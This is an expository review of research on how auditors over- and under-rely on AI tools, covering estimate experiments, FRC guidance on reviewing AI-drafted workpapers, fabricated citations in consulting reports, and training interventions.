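The experiment is good evidence that the source of the work affects how skeptical auditors are, but weaker evidence of over-reliance. Programs are usually more dependable than tired junior staff at structured tasks such as matching invoices. Auditors might have carried that reasonable expectation into the experiment, where the work was identical.

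Newer experiments often start from the opposite concern, that auditors will rely too little on AI. Watson (2024, *Through the Looking Glass*) tried to reduce algorithm aversion and found that people relied more on an AI tool when they saw its past reliability. Explaining how the tool worked had no significant effect, though Watson thinks the study was probably too small to detect one. The Illinois CPA Society describes highly experienced auditors who discounted a specialist's AI-supported advice after reflecting on their weakest skills. They had largely ranked data analytics and IT among those skills.

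These results are compatible with those of Peters, because auditors may trust a program to match invoices and still distrust it on matters of judgment. But they do show that auditors don't believe everything AI produces. Research has also concentrated on what tools find. Li's *Behavioral challenges to professional skepticism in auditors' data analytics journey* groups the problems under auditors' attitudes, the data, the anomalies that analytics identifies, mindsets and social contexts. The case where a tool identifies no anomalies doesn't fit neatly under any of these headings.

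The bank experiment is therefore reasonably good evidence that auditors overrate clean results from weak tests. The evidence that they do so because a machine did the testing is weaker, and comes mainly from Peters and from Swinney's study of a much older expert system. A better experiment would give auditors identical work attributed to either a person or an AI tool, with either a clean result or a flag, and tell them how often each source misses misstatements. Automation bias would lead auditors to overtrust the tool whether or not it flagged anything, whereas motivated acceptance would lead them to overtrust clean results from either source.

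In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters propose an experiment in which auditors either complete a task on loan losses themselves or prompt a generative AI to do it. They predict that those who use the AI will be less motivated and show poorer judgment on a later task. If they are right, even a correct clean result could do harm, because the auditor would put less effort into the next account.

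## Weighing an AI estimate against management's

An AI system's estimate can lead to a dispute between the auditor and the client. Suppose management values a patent or sets an allowance for loans that customers will not repay, and the audit firm's system produces a different figure. The auditor then has to decide what adjustment, or correction, to ask management to make. If the two figures are $28 million apart, the auditor could propose the full $28 million, nothing, or any amount in between. Researchers use the proposed amount to measure how much the auditor relies on the system, since an auditor who fully accepted its figure would propose the whole difference.

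### The loan-loss experiment

The main evidence that auditors discount an AI system's estimate comes from an experiment by Commerford and colleagues. An earlier version of their paper, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, describes it in detail. The participants were 170 audit seniors from the Big Four firms, who averaged about four years' experience. Only 4% had worked with an AI system on an audit.

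Each senior took charge of auditing a fictional bank's allowance for loan losses. The allowance depended heavily on collateral, because a bank loses less on a bad loan if it can sell a valuable building. Property prices had been rising, so many appraisals were out of date. Both the bank and the audit firm had adjusted them upward, the bank by more. According to the case, the audit firm had looked at three property price indices, and management only at the two most aggressive ones. The audit firm's figures implied that the bank had overstated its earnings by $28 million. Management said it was confident in its method and preferred not to adjust.

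The researchers told some seniors that the audit firm's evidence came from its in-house valuation specialists, and told others that it came from the firm's own AI system. The method and the resulting report were the same, and both groups learned that the firm considered the source "reasonably accurate" and had approved it as audit evidence.

The researchers also varied how management had updated the collateral values. In the objective version, management applied detailed monthly market data to every property in the same way. In the subjective version, it relied on loan officers and credit analysts, who could use comparable sales, local trends or conversations with brokers. Management's final values were the same in both versions.

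| Average adjustment proposed, out of $28 million | Human specialists | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Management used subjective inputs | $22.1 million | $19.9 million |
| Management used objective inputs | $19.8 million | $11.2 million |

When management's inputs were subjective, the difference between the two sources was small enough to be due to chance. When the inputs were objective, seniors with the AI evidence proposed $8.6 million less. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about $4 million to $13 million, so the effect could be modest or very large.

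An estimate can be biased even when its inputs are objective. The market data made management's estimate look more solid but no harder to manipulate, because management could still have changed the value of every building by swapping one price index for another.

The researchers' explanation is that as one side's evidence becomes more persuasive, people give the other side's less weight, especially if it comes from a computer. The seniors' ratings fit this account. They rated management's evidence more highly when its inputs were objective, whichever source opposed it. But the higher ratings led to clearly smaller adjustments only when the opposing evidence came from the AI system. The aversion therefore seems to have affected how the seniors used management's evidence, not how good they thought it was.

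The link between the discount and management's inputs is less certain. The researchers excluded 29 seniors who gave wrong answers about the source of the evidence or management's method, 12 of them from the group with AI evidence and objective inputs. With all 29 included, the extra discount for objective inputs was no longer statistically significant.

The case was also set at the end of 2017, when an AI valuation system was a novelty. Auditors who now use AI every week may react differently, but familiarity won't necessarily help. Aghazadeh and colleagues cite a later experiment in which auditors who heard second-hand about a specialist's errors discounted evidence from an AI system more heavily than evidence from a person.

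### Systems that learn and memos that explain

Auditors may be more willing to rely on a system if they believe it can adapt. *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates* (Ulla and Commerford, 2023) compares a static valuation system, which keeps the same prediction method, with a learning system, which can find new predictors and change each predictor's weight.

In the first experiment, 100 auditors examined an oil and gas company that had written down a drilling patent by $13.2 million. The audit firm's system forecast slower growth in revenue from the patent, which implied a further write-down of $10.5 million. The auditors also saw four forecasts of natural gas prices, a major influence on that revenue. Some auditors saw smooth forecasts, while others saw volatile forecasts that were far apart but had the same yearly averages.

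When the forecasts were far apart, auditors proposed an average adjustment of $6.59 million if the system could learn and $4.97 million if it was static. When the forecasts were smooth, the average was lower for the learning system, at $5.74 million compared with $6.73 million for the static one, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Even the first difference fell just short of the usual threshold for significance on the more lenient one-tailed test.

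The second experiment used 145 people with business degrees, who played company managers. They estimated the patent's value and then saw a system's estimate that was always 20% lower. When gas prices were very uncertain, they moved 75% of the way toward a learning system's figure and 63% toward a static system's. When prices were more predictable, they moved 62% of the way toward the learning system's figure and 64% toward the static system's.

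In both experiments, people relied more on the learning system than on the static one when uncertainty was high, but apparently for different reasons. Uncertainty appeared to reduce the auditors' reliance on the static system, while it increased the graduates' reliance on the learning system. Ulla and Commerford suggest that the graduates may have become attached to their own estimates and gave them up more readily only when the system seemed particularly suited to the task.

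Neither experiment included a human specialist, so neither can show that a learning system would close the gap found in the loan-loss experiment. The participants also only read that the system could learn and never saw it do so. Ulla told Gies Business that how a firm describes a system's capabilities can significantly influence how far people rely on it. Such a description is helpful if the system is good, but a firm could also use it to increase reliance on a bad one. A learning system may do worse than a static one in a volatile market if it treats a brief price spike as a trend.

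Commerford and Holman asked 98 audit managers to evaluate an insurer's $560 million reserve for claims, and varied how much the audit firm's specialist explained. The insurer expected people to travel 16% less after the pandemic than before it, while the specialist expected them to travel only 10% less. More travel means more car accidents, so the specialist's estimate was higher, at $588 million. Some managers received a memo that briefly outlined the specialist's method and assumptions. Others received the same memo with an extra section on the factors behind the travel forecast.

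With the brief memo, managers proposed adjustments of $19.2 million when the specialist was a person and $12.8 million when it was an AI system. With the detailed memo, the figures were $15.7 million and $16.7 million. About half of the change in the gap came from greater reliance on the AI system, and the rest came from less reliance on the person. Neither change was statistically significant by itself, so the split is uncertain. Still, it suggests that some apparent aversion to AI is too much deference to human experts.

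The experiment had no correct answer, so it cannot show whether the detailed memo improved anyone's judgment. A detailed explanation of a poor travel forecast might have been just as persuasive.

### How executives respond

The seniors in the loan-loss experiment thought management would be less likely to accept an adjustment if the evidence came mainly from an AI system. Research on executives suggests that their view is too pessimistic as a general rule.

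*How do financial executives respond to the use of artificial intelligence* (Estep, Griffith and MacKenzie, 2024) combined a survey of financial executives with an experiment. According to the Wisconsin School of Business' *Are Financial Managers Ready to Act on AI Audit Data?* (2026), the experiment had 115 participants, 62% of them chief executives, chief financial officers or controllers. All participants considered a fictional company's patent and saw the auditor's estimate of its value. The researchers told them that the company used either human valuation specialists or an AI system, and that the auditor's estimate came from either a person or an AI system.

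When the company itself used AI, executives moved nearly 20% closer to the auditor's figure if it came from AI rather than a person, a difference of $1,045,391 in the patent's value. When the company used human specialists, executives found the auditor's AI and human estimates about equally reasonable.

Because the researchers assigned whether the company used AI, the result does not show that executives with more experience of AI trust it more. The executives may have been trying to be consistent, since an executive whose own valuation comes from AI cannot easily reject the auditor's figure for coming from AI. The Wisconsin School of Business adds that when clients use AI, the bigger risk for an audit firm may be not using it, but that seems too strong a conclusion from an experiment with about 29 executives in each group.

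The size of the adjustment may matter too. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Audit Evidence on Auditor-Client Negotiations*, Godewatta, Phang and colleagues (2025) asked financial executives to set a counteroffer, a goal and a limit for a negotiation over the value of a patent. Executives planned to concede more to AI evidence than to a human specialist's when the auditor's adjustment was within the range they expected, but less when it exceeded that range, apparently because they then found the AI evidence less credible.

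AI evidence seems to persuade executives least when the adjustment is an unpleasant surprise, which is when auditors most need persuasive evidence. The seniors may therefore have been right about their own client, which was confident in its figures and faced a $28 million correction. An auditor in that position could warn the client early about the likely size of the adjustment, then give the strongest explanation available.

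The purpose of an estimate also affects how people use an algorithm's advice. Accounting researchers distinguish operating decisions, such as whether to sell an asset, from reporting decisions, such as what value to disclose to a lender. Aghazadeh and colleagues gave some online participants an operating decision about a house and others a reporting decision. Without information about accuracy, participants moved 53% of the way toward the algorithm's figure when deciding whether to sell, and 72% when reporting the value on a loan application. Seeing the algorithm's accuracy rate raised the shift to 65% for the selling decision but made no significant difference for the loan application.

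A follow-up experiment with 101 people suggests why. Participants chose either an algorithm or a real estate agent to help them value the house for a loan application. When the researchers asked for an objective estimate, 54% preferred the algorithm, compared with 37% when they asked for an accurate one. The difference could be due to chance, but participants also thought that people were more prone to bias and algorithms more prone to error.

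If managers think the same way, they may like using an algorithm for reported figures because it looks neutral. This could cause trouble for auditors, because the seniors in the loan-loss experiment discounted their own firm's AI evidence most when management's inputs looked objective. Whether an estimate from the client's AI system would have the same effect on auditors is an open question.

### Can the discount be reasonable?

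An auditor can ask a valuation specialist why they valued an office building in Indianapolis below management's estimate. An opaque system may offer only the number, which the auditor then has to defend to the finance director, the engagement partner and perhaps an inspector. Ulla and Commerford note that static systems behave more predictably and are easier to document, which might lead accountants to prefer them. An AI estimate deserves less weight if the system provides no explanation for it or has no record of accuracy on similar assets.

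This argument fits some real systems better than it fits the experiments. The two sources in the loan-loss experiment used the same method and produced the same report, so the AI evidence was no harder to explain from the file. The seniors worried more about the AI system's expertise, but the results held when the researchers adjusted for that worry, and when they adjusted for how likely the seniors thought management was to be convinced. These adjustments are not conclusive, because the seniors gave the ratings after proposing their figures and may have been justifying those figures.

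A rough calculation shows how much of the gap a consistent discount could explain. Suppose auditors give each side's evidence a fixed strength and divide the $28 million in proportion. When management's inputs were subjective, seniors with human specialists proposed $22.1 million, leaving $5.9 million, which implies they gave the specialists about 3.8 times as much weight as management. When the inputs were objective, the ratio was 2.4, so objective inputs made management's evidence about 1.6 times as strong.

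Seniors with the AI system gave it about 2.5 times as much weight as management when the inputs were subjective. If the discount for AI evidence were consistent, the ratio for objective inputs would be 2.5 divided by 1.6, or about 1.6, which implies an adjustment of roughly $17 million. The seniors proposed $11.2 million, so a consistent discount would explain less than a third of the $8.6 million gap. Chance could account for much of the rest, because the averages are imprecise. Opacity alone is not a good explanation for it, since the AI system was equally opaque in both versions.

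The other experiments also give mixed support to the idea that auditors were reasonably avoiding evidence they could not explain. Managers who read a longer memo relied more on the AI system, which is reasonable if a better explanation makes evidence stronger. But those who read the brief memo relied considerably on a human specialist whose explanation was no fuller than the system's. And the auditors facing uncertain gas prices preferred the learning system, even though it would normally be harder to document.

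Even when the auditor has good reason to doubt a system, a smaller adjustment may not be the right response. The auditor could ask a specialist to appraise a few of the buildings and see which estimate is closer to the appraisals. Expecting management to resist is an even worse reason to propose a smaller adjustment. An auditor who believes the bank's earnings are $20 million too high, but proposes $11 million because management is more likely to accept it, has let the client influence the audit before the negotiation starts.

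### Distrusting estimates and trusting clean results

Auditors who discount an AI estimate may still trust an AI tool that finds nothing wrong. These tendencies seem less contradictory when we consider how accepting each output affects the auditors, not just how much they trust machines.

| | Clean result | Estimate that contradicts management |
|---|---|---|
| **Cost of accepting it** | Little or no further work | More analysis and a negotiation |
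| **Client pressure** | Toward accepting it | Toward rejecting it |
| **Accountability** | Any error may stay hidden for years | The auditor has to defend the figure at once |

Most of the evidence on how the prospect of extra work affects auditors comes from outside AI, in Glover, Prawitt and Wilks's finding that auditors prefer clean results. None of the three experiments on auditors' adjustments varied how much work accepting the system's figure would create.

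Koreff and Perreault tested pressure to favor the client's answer more directly, but in their experiment the pressure came from the engagement partner. In all three adjustment experiments, the audit firm's figure would have reduced the client's profit. No participant received an AI estimate that agreed with management's or would have increased profit.

Evidence on how accountability affects reliance on algorithms is mixed. Participants valuing a house relied more on the algorithm when they had to report the value to a lender, but Aghazadeh and colleagues also cite research in which people discounted algorithms more when the risk of inspection was high. One possible explanation is that an algorithm helps people defend a figure nobody has challenged, but is less useful for overruling someone else's figure. To test this, researchers would have to vary the two situations in a single experiment.

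Cost and client pressure cannot fully explain the results, because the seniors in the loan-loss experiment faced the same client and the same work whether their evidence came from a person or an AI system. They must also have found the AI evidence easier to dismiss. One possible explanation is that auditors want to avoid a dispute but need a defensible reason to do so. Management's market data gave the seniors such a reason, but the loan officers' judgment did not. A tool that finds nothing wrong also gives auditors such a reason. This explanation fits the results, but no experiment has tested it as a whole.

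A simpler explanation, which doesn't involve client pressure, is that auditors may trust software with structured tasks, like those Peters studied, but not with complex estimates, like the one Commerford and colleagues used. The studies also used different auditors, and none has shown the same person making both mistakes.

An experiment could separate the two accounts by giving auditors an AI estimate that supports management. If they discounted it as heavily as one that contradicts management, the problem would be distrust of software on matters of judgment, and better explanations might help. If they accepted it readily, they would be responding mainly to the client, and better explanations would probably help less.

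## Reviewing workpapers drafted by generative AI

A workpaper drafted by generative AI gives a reviewer more to check than an AI estimate, which is a single number. The workpaper might contain forty statements, a dozen citations and a conclusion, any of which could be wrong. It might even describe work that nobody did. Once a reviewer approves it, the partner and any later inspector will treat it as the record of the work done.

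### From first drafts to agents

The PCAOB's *Staff Update on Outreach Activities* (2024) describes how audit firms, mainly larger ones, were using generative AI, which produces new text or other content in response to a prompt. The firms used it mostly for administrative work and research. Some let staff use it to write first drafts of memos and presentations, or to search the firm's own accounting and auditing guidance. Some did not allow it in audit procedures because they worried about client data and unreliable output.

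Since then, the tools have moved into the audit work itself. In April 2025, KPMG released agents for procedures such as searching for liabilities the client has not recorded and vouching expenses, which means tracing a recorded expense to an invoice or other document (KPMG, 2025). KPMG's assistants also look for risks in meeting minutes, according to International Accounting Bulletin. In April 2026, EY announced a global roll-out of agents intended for 160,000 audits, and it expects them to support every audit activity by 2028 (EY, 2026; The Paypers, *EY launches agentic AI in audit across global and MENA markets*). The same month, KPMG said it would soon test agents that choose and direct other agents, starting with audits of physical assets and revenue processes (Bloomberg Law, *KPMG to Test Advanced AI Agents in Next Phase for Audits*, 2026).

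The firms' announcements show which AI tools auditors can use, but not how often they use them or how well the tools work. According to KPMG's *AI and technology*, all of the firm's audit professionals, who number 95,000 or more, use its Clara AI, but that figure could include people who only look up one accounting rule a week.

A junior auditor who uses AI only to write up a test has still seen the invoices and can answer a manager's questions about them. But if an AI agent reads the invoices, compares the amounts and writes up the result, the junior who submits the workpaper may know little more about the invoices than the manager does. In 2024 some firms told the PCAOB that they expected supervisors to review AI-assisted work as diligently as any other. That may no longer be enough, because equally diligent reviewers will find fewer errors if the preparer can't explain the evidence.

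### Where the FRC expects problems

An AI tool can harm an audit in three ways, according to the FRC's March 2026 guidance. Its output may be deficient, auditors may misuse output that is sound, or the way the tool is used in the firm's methodology may not meet auditing standards.

The FRC lists five faults in the output of language models. To see what they might look like, suppose a customer is suing a manufacturer over faulty pumps, and the manufacturer has set aside $2 million for the claim. An AI tool drafts the audit memo from the lawyers' letter, the board minutes and the manufacturer's correspondence.

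| Fault | Example in the draft | How a reviewer could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination (invented information) | A call with the lawyers that never took place | Ask for the notes of the call |
| Omission (missing information that belongs there) | Nothing about a second customer's complaint over the same pumps | Read the correspondence |
| Distortion (a changed meaning or emphasis) | "The lawyers expect a loss of $2 million," when their letter says at least $2 million | Read the letter |
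| Faulty reasoning (an unsupported or illogical conclusion) | The provision is adequate because it equals last year's | Follow the argument |
| Inconsistency (a conflict within the text or with earlier output) | A provision of $2 million on page 1 and $2.4 million on page 3 | Compare the pages |

A reviewer can catch weak arguments and conflicting figures by reading only the draft, but has to look at the evidence to catch a call that never happened, a complaint that was left out or an estimate that was changed.

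Auditors can cause faults too. In one of the FRC's examples, an auditor uploads last year's memo as background, and the tool gives weight to facts about the company that are no longer true. In another, the auditor asks for a summary of a complex document but gives no further instructions. The tool shortens every part by about the same amount, although some parts matter much more to the audit.

With agents, a small error at one step can grow as later steps process it. If each of ten steps is right 98% of the time and nothing corrects the errors, all ten will be right only about 82% of the time. The model in charge can also drift from the original goal as it repeatedly compresses its instructions to save space. The FRC therefore suggests building reviews into the workflow so that a person or another program can catch an error before it spreads.

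An auditor can misuse a tool that works perfectly. Suppose the tool searches contracts for leases and summarizes what it finds. An auditor might mistake this for a summary of the whole contract and miss a clause that requires the company to record a provision. A methodology fails when the firm itself makes this kind of mistake, for example by telling teams that an AI procedure provides more assurance than it does.

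The FRC groups remedies for deficient output under system design, certification, staff education and governance, and human review. Certification means checking a tool for a particular use before releasing it. Firms usually can't examine a language model's training data because vendors may not share it, so they must rely more on testing the model's output. They may also need to recertify the tool after an update changes how it performs.

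Good test results and well-trained staff can justify a lighter review of AI-drafted workpapers. But if auditors write their own prompts, the firm's central tests are a weaker guide to how the tool will perform, so reviewers may have to do more. This could soon matter at KPMG. Microsoft, whose technology KPMG's platform uses, says the firm's auditors will be able to build custom agents for testing and documentation. A team's newly built agent will not have the test record of a tool that the whole firm uses.

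### Why the auditor still reads the minutes

In the FRC's example of a firm that uses AI to summarize board minutes, the tool first splits the year's minutes into passages and gives each a permanent reference that the summary can cite. A language model then summarizes each meeting, reviews all the minutes together for themes that emerge only over the whole year, and combines the results.

Specialists write the prompts, which instruct the model to include matters of uncertain relevance and to add nothing that is not in the minutes. The firm tests the tool on minutes from companies of different sizes and industries and improves the prompts when it finds faults, but it does not require perfect accuracy.

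The auditor must still read the minutes to confirm that the summary is complete and accurate. The firm considered whether a more complex system might make this unnecessary, but it was very uncertain whether current models could be consistent enough. It decided that a simpler tool with a human reader was a more efficient way to get the confidence it needed. Because someone will read the minutes, the firm can also tolerate more mistakes from the tool.

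If the auditor reads everything carefully, the tool may save very little time. Suppose the minutes are 180 pages long, and the auditor takes two minutes to read a page and two hours to write up the results. Without the tool, the work takes eight hours. With it, the auditor still spends six hours reading, and perhaps one more checking the summary, so the tool saves an hour.

The tool saves much more time if the auditor reads less carefully. An auditor who spends two minutes on each of the 30 pages the tool cites, thirty seconds on each of the other 150 and an hour checking the summary will finish in three and a quarter hours. But most of that saving comes from skimming the pages that would contain anything the tool left out. The firm's rule has a similar weakness. It requires a closer look at cited passages when the summary is surprising or affects the risk assessment, so a matter the tool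 left out gets only the general reading.

The tool could still improve the audit without saving much time. If it finds 80% of the important matters and a careful auditor finds 90% of the rest, together they find 98%. If the auditor skims and finds only half of the rest, the total falls to 90%, the same as a careful auditor working alone. With even less attention, the audit is worse than it would be if a careful auditor did it without the tool. These figures assume that the matters the tool misses are no harder for a person to spot than the others, which may be optimistic.

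In the FRC's contract-review example, by contrast, the tool picks out higher-risk contracts for testing, and the firm does not require anyone to check how the tool classified each one. Auditors only have to consider whether the results fit their understanding of the company and watch for signs that the tool is missing risks. This could save a lot of time, but the firm has to rely much more on its earlier tests of the tool.

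### Why a fluent draft is hard to review

Reviewers may overlook omissions because they naturally judge what is on the page. In ICAEW's test, for example, one AI model missed the warning sign in the high turnover of finance staff. A manager who already knew the company would have had the best chance of noticing the omission.

Requiring a model to cite its sources makes it less likely to invent something and saves the reviewer from searching for the relevant passage. But citations can also look like evidence that someone has already checked the work. A draft could say "The lawyers expect a loss of $2 million" and correctly refer to page 2 of the lawyers' letter, yet misstate what that page says, so the reviewer still has to read it.

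AI can also remove small slips that might have made a reader suspicious. The FRC's website offers a version of the 2026 guidance that an AI tool converted from the PDF, with a warning that no human has verified the conversion. The PDF misspells "responsibility" in a table and has a sentence that breaks off partway. The web version corrects the spelling and ends the broken sentence with a period. These changes are harmless, but in a workpaper, such slips can show a reviewer where the writer was rushed. A similar warning would be useful on AI-drafted workpapers, because a manager is less likely to mistake a draft for finished work if it is marked as unchecked.

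According to an Accounting Today opinion piece, *The AI revolution in accounting is real. So is the new risk*, a hallucinated audit memo looks exactly like a real one and carries no warning. That is a little too strong, since a firm can instruct its tool to flag uncertain statements, and the contract-review tool passes doubtful cases to a person. But statements the tool does not flag can also be wrong. If it flags three of the forty statements in a memo, a busy reviewer may check those three and assume that the rest are correct.

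Reviewers may also assume that the preparer has checked the draft. For example, if the preparer catches 60% of the errors and the reviewer catches half of the rest, 20% survive. If the reviewer trusts the preparer and catches only 10% of what remains, 36% survive. If the preparer also relies on the reviewer to find problems and catches only 30%, then 63% survive. The audit file would show the same two sign-offs in all three cases.

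### Reviewing the lawsuit memo

A reviewer can guard against these problems by forming a view before reading the draft. For the lawsuit memo, the reviewer might read the lawyers' letter and note what a good memo must cover, such as how much the company could lose and whether other customers have complained about the pumps. The FRC says a review may involve forming an independent view of some or all of the output, for instance by identifying risks oneself and comparing them with the AI's list. Spending fifteen minutes on this would be worthwhile for a disputed lawsuit, but probably not for a routine memo about office rent.

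The reviewer then traces the draft's claims to their sources. If four of its forty statements are wrong, checking ten at random gives about a 70% chance of finding at least one. If the only wrong statement is the one that decides whether $2 million is enough, the chance of finding it is 25%. The reviewer should therefore check every statement that the conclusion depends on and sample the rest. Claims about the audit work need tracing too. If the draft says the team called the lawyers on March 3, someone should have notes of the call.

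Tracing a draft's statements back to the evidence can't reveal what the draft omits. To find omissions, the reviewer has to start with the evidence and check whether the important points are in the draft. Searching the minutes and correspondence for "pump," "complaint" and "claim" might turn up the second customer in a few minutes. The reviewer should also check which documents the tool received, because the draft can't include a complaint from a folder that nobody uploaded.

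A second language model can help with this search. The FRC notes that different models may have different capabilities and biases, so one may catch what another missed. But if the complaint is missing from the documents both models receive, neither will find it, and their agreement might make the reviewer more confident.

Finally, the workpaper should record what the reviewer checked and changed. For example, the reviewer might write that they corrected the lawyers' estimate to "at least $2 million" and added the second complaint, and that the team then asked management about further claims. In the FRC's board-minutes example, the firm requires the file to show that the team used the tool and how the output affected its further work and conclusions. Recording corrections as well would help a firm learn where the tool fails. If a reviewer approves fifty drafts without changing anything, someone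 else should recheck a few of them.

A proper review takes time. If a person needs three hours to write the lawsuit memo and one hour to review the AI's version, the tool saves two hours. If the review also takes three hours, the tool saves no time, and the firm should ask whether it suits this kind of work.

### Studies of auditors and language models

Holmstrom and Peters plan two experiments, with 120 auditors each, to test their prediction that using generative AI weakens auditors' motivation and later judgment. In the first, junior auditors either analyze a bank's loan losses themselves or see a ChatGPT-type program do most of the work and then document the result. Both groups spend the same amount of time and then answer questions about their motivation.

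In the second experiment, more senior auditors do the same task and then judge the loan-loss allowance of a different client. The second case contains obvious warning signs as well as subtler ones that auditors can find only by combining several pieces of information. The software records how long they look at each piece. Before this case, half the auditors rank reasons for enjoying their work for its own sake, while the others rank something unrelated. If AI harms judgment by reducing motivation, ranking those reasons should lessen the harm.

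Holmstrom and Peters do not appear to have published results yet. Their proposal specifies ChatGPT 4.0, which is now several model generations old. The second experiment would have only about 30 people in each of four groups. Comparing two groups of that size would reliably detect only a large difference, roughly 0.7 standard deviations, so finding no effect would be weak evidence that none exists.

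Even a clear effect would not show whether auditors can find errors in AI drafts. The researchers chose a first task that the AI can complete without human help because they want to measure the effect on the next task. They expect that auditors and generative AI together will probably outperform either alone, but they worry that the gain on one task may reduce performance on another.

Chai, Nicholson and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Generative AI on Professional Judgement*, identify three ways ChatGPT is affecting accounting and auditing: it can act as a sparring partner, create feedback loops between people and AI, and encroach on human judgment. The sparring partner role is the most encouraging, and it fits the advice to form a view first, since an auditor needs an opinion before ChatGPT can challenge it. An auditor who asks ChatGPT for the opinion and then edits the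 wording is closer to letting it encroach on their judgment. These categories do not show how often either happens or how many errors get through. The paper concerns models from 2025 or earlier.

### Invented sources in published reports

Large accounting firms have failed to catch fabricated material, although the best-documented recent cases did not involve audits. In June 2026 KPMG withdrew a report on agentic AI after organizations including UBS and Britain's National Health Service said its claims about them were untrue (Constantin, *KPMG pulled its AI report*, 2026). KPMG had published the report in October 2025 (Sherman, *Report on AI use in business rife with AI hallucinations*, 2026). GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, examined the report's 45 citations and attributed the errors to AI.

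The following month the Financial Times reported on four PwC publications from the Middle East, about AI and electric vehicles, with fake footnotes and made-up sources. GPTZero had flagged the errors, and the newspaper verified them. One report cited a PwC survey of chief executives, but the footnote led to a news article that did not mention the survey. The web address in another footnote still contained a ChatGPT tag. Constantin (2026), in *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop*, also names EY and Deloitte as earlier cases.

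The KPMG and PwC reports were "thought leadership," which firms publish to show potential clients their expertise. They did not support any audit opinion, and the people who approved them may have followed much looser rules than an audit team would. The PwC reports appeared between 2024 and 2026, according to TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations*, so at least some of the errors probably came from older models than auditors use now. These cases are therefore weak evidence of how often AI-drafted workpapers contain invented facts.

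Anyone who followed PwC's footnote would have seen that the survey it cited wasn't there, so either nobody checked it or nobody acted on what they found. A false citation is one of the easiest faults to find in an AI draft, so reviewers who miss one are unlikely to notice that a summary leaves something out.

UBS and the NHS could object to KPMG's claims because KPMG had published them. Workpapers are confidential, so the absence of similar scandals about audits is only weak evidence that workpapers contain no false claims. If a memo described a call that never took place, the lawyers would probably never see it. An inspector might discover the error, but only by choosing that audit, reading that memo and asking for the notes of the call.

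## Interventions that correct over-reliance and under-reliance

An audit firm can over-rely and under-rely on AI at the same time. Its managers may approve citations that AI invented, while its seniors propose smaller adjustments when the evidence comes from software. A general campaign to build trust in the tools, or doubt about them, would reduce one problem and worsen the other. Firms therefore have to match the remedy to the error, then check that it helped auditors judge better when to rely on the tools, rather than just making them rely on the tools more or less.

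### Better judgment or just more reliance?

Suppose a training course raises the share of correct outputs that auditors accept from 60% to 80%. This reduces under-reliance, but the course may also have led auditors to accept more wrong outputs.

| | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| After a course that raises reliance | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
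| After a course that improves discrimination | 80% | 20% | 60 points |

The course in the middle row has not calibrated anyone. Auditors accept 20 points more of everything and are no better at telling good output from bad. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people separate signals from noise, gives the same answer. Its standard measure is:

d′ = z(share of correct outputs accepted) − z(share of wrong outputs accepted)

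Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. The value of d′ is about 1.1 in the first two rows and about 1.7 in the last.

A course that only raises reliance could still be worth the money. If the tool is right on 90 outputs in 100, and the course raises the number of correct outputs auditors accept from 54 to 72 and the number of wrong ones from 2 to 4, the firm gains 18 correct acceptances and 2 wrong ones. The firm benefits unless accepting a wrong output does more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, which it easily could if the tool missed a fraud. If the tool were right only half the time, the same course would add 10 of each.

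Researchers can distinguish these courses only if participants see both good and bad output. In most experiments on auditors, participants see only one kind.

### Getting auditors to use sound output

People may resist an algorithm less if they have some say in what it does. Research outside accounting supports this idea, and Commerford and four co-authors tested it on auditors in an experiment published in *Contemporary Accounting Research* (Ivy College of Business' *Control Issues*). Eilifsen and Kinserdal describe the design in *DigAudit*. The participants were 169 auditors in Norway with an average of 9.3 years' experience, and the client was a salmon farmer. Salmon take about 15 months to mature and nobody trades half-grown fish, so the value of the stock depends on forecasts of future prices. The audit firm's forecast differed from management's.

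The firm's estimate came from either human specialists or an AI system. All the auditors made the same assessments relating to the estimate, but only some learned that the specialists or system would take their assessments into account, so the experiment isolates the effect of feeling that they had contributed. The auditors then predicted the likely adjustment after discussion with management. This measure mixes reliance with bargaining, because an auditor could fully believe the AI system and still expect management to negotiate a smaller adjustment.

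Eilifsen and Kinserdal outline their study's design without reporting results, but they summarize the findings of a related experiment by Holmstrom. In that experiment, senior auditors relied less on an independent estimate when the method behind it was harder to understand. A sense of ownership made them rely on it more, although Holmstrom found this pattern specifically among auditors with relevant experience.

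Auditors who have real input into a system's estimate may count their own view twice, a problem that does not arise when they only feel they have input. For example, an auditor who expects a provision of $10 million might enter that figure into a system that would otherwise estimate $14 million. If the system gives the auditor's figure a weight of 20%, it will return $13.2 million. If the auditor then moves 80% of the way from $10 million to the system's figure, they will settle on about $12.6 million. The problem is worse if the $10 million came from management's forecast, because the system's figure is then no longer independent of the client.

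A sense of ownership may also help auditors who inherit an analytic test. Li and colleagues tried to create some of that sense by giving auditors a memo describing how others had built the test. NC State's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* (2025) reports that 34% of auditors who received the memo acted on the red flag, compared with 26% of those who inherited the test without it.

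The researchers conclude that the memo helps, but an 8-point gap between groups of this size could easily arise by chance. Every participant also saw a genuine red flag, so the study could not test whether the memo makes auditors pursue false alarms just as eagerly. If it does, it would raise reliance on flags without improving auditors' choice of which to pursue. The memo still takes little effort and is worth having for other reasons.

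*What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* (Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues, 2026) argues that firms' enthusiasm for digital skills makes experienced auditors feel inadequate, and that they protect themselves by disparaging advice that relies on AI. The paper proposes self-affirmation as a remedy, using a short exercise in which auditors write about why their strongest professional skills matter. Many of the auditors who did the exercise chose analytical thinking and problem solving.

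The researchers ran two paper-based experiments at audit firms and training events in the Netherlands, according to Gies Business. Auditors assessed a discount rate that management had set aggressively, and they received advice from a specialist who relied either more or less on AI. Auditors who had written about their strongest skills did not discount the more AI-reliant advice the way those who had written about their weakest skills did. The second experiment added a neutral group, who wrote about what they had seen on their way to work. Auditors who had written about their strengths gave the more AI-reliant advice more weight than this group did. Gies Business quotes the researchers as calling the effects "really strong" but gives no figures.

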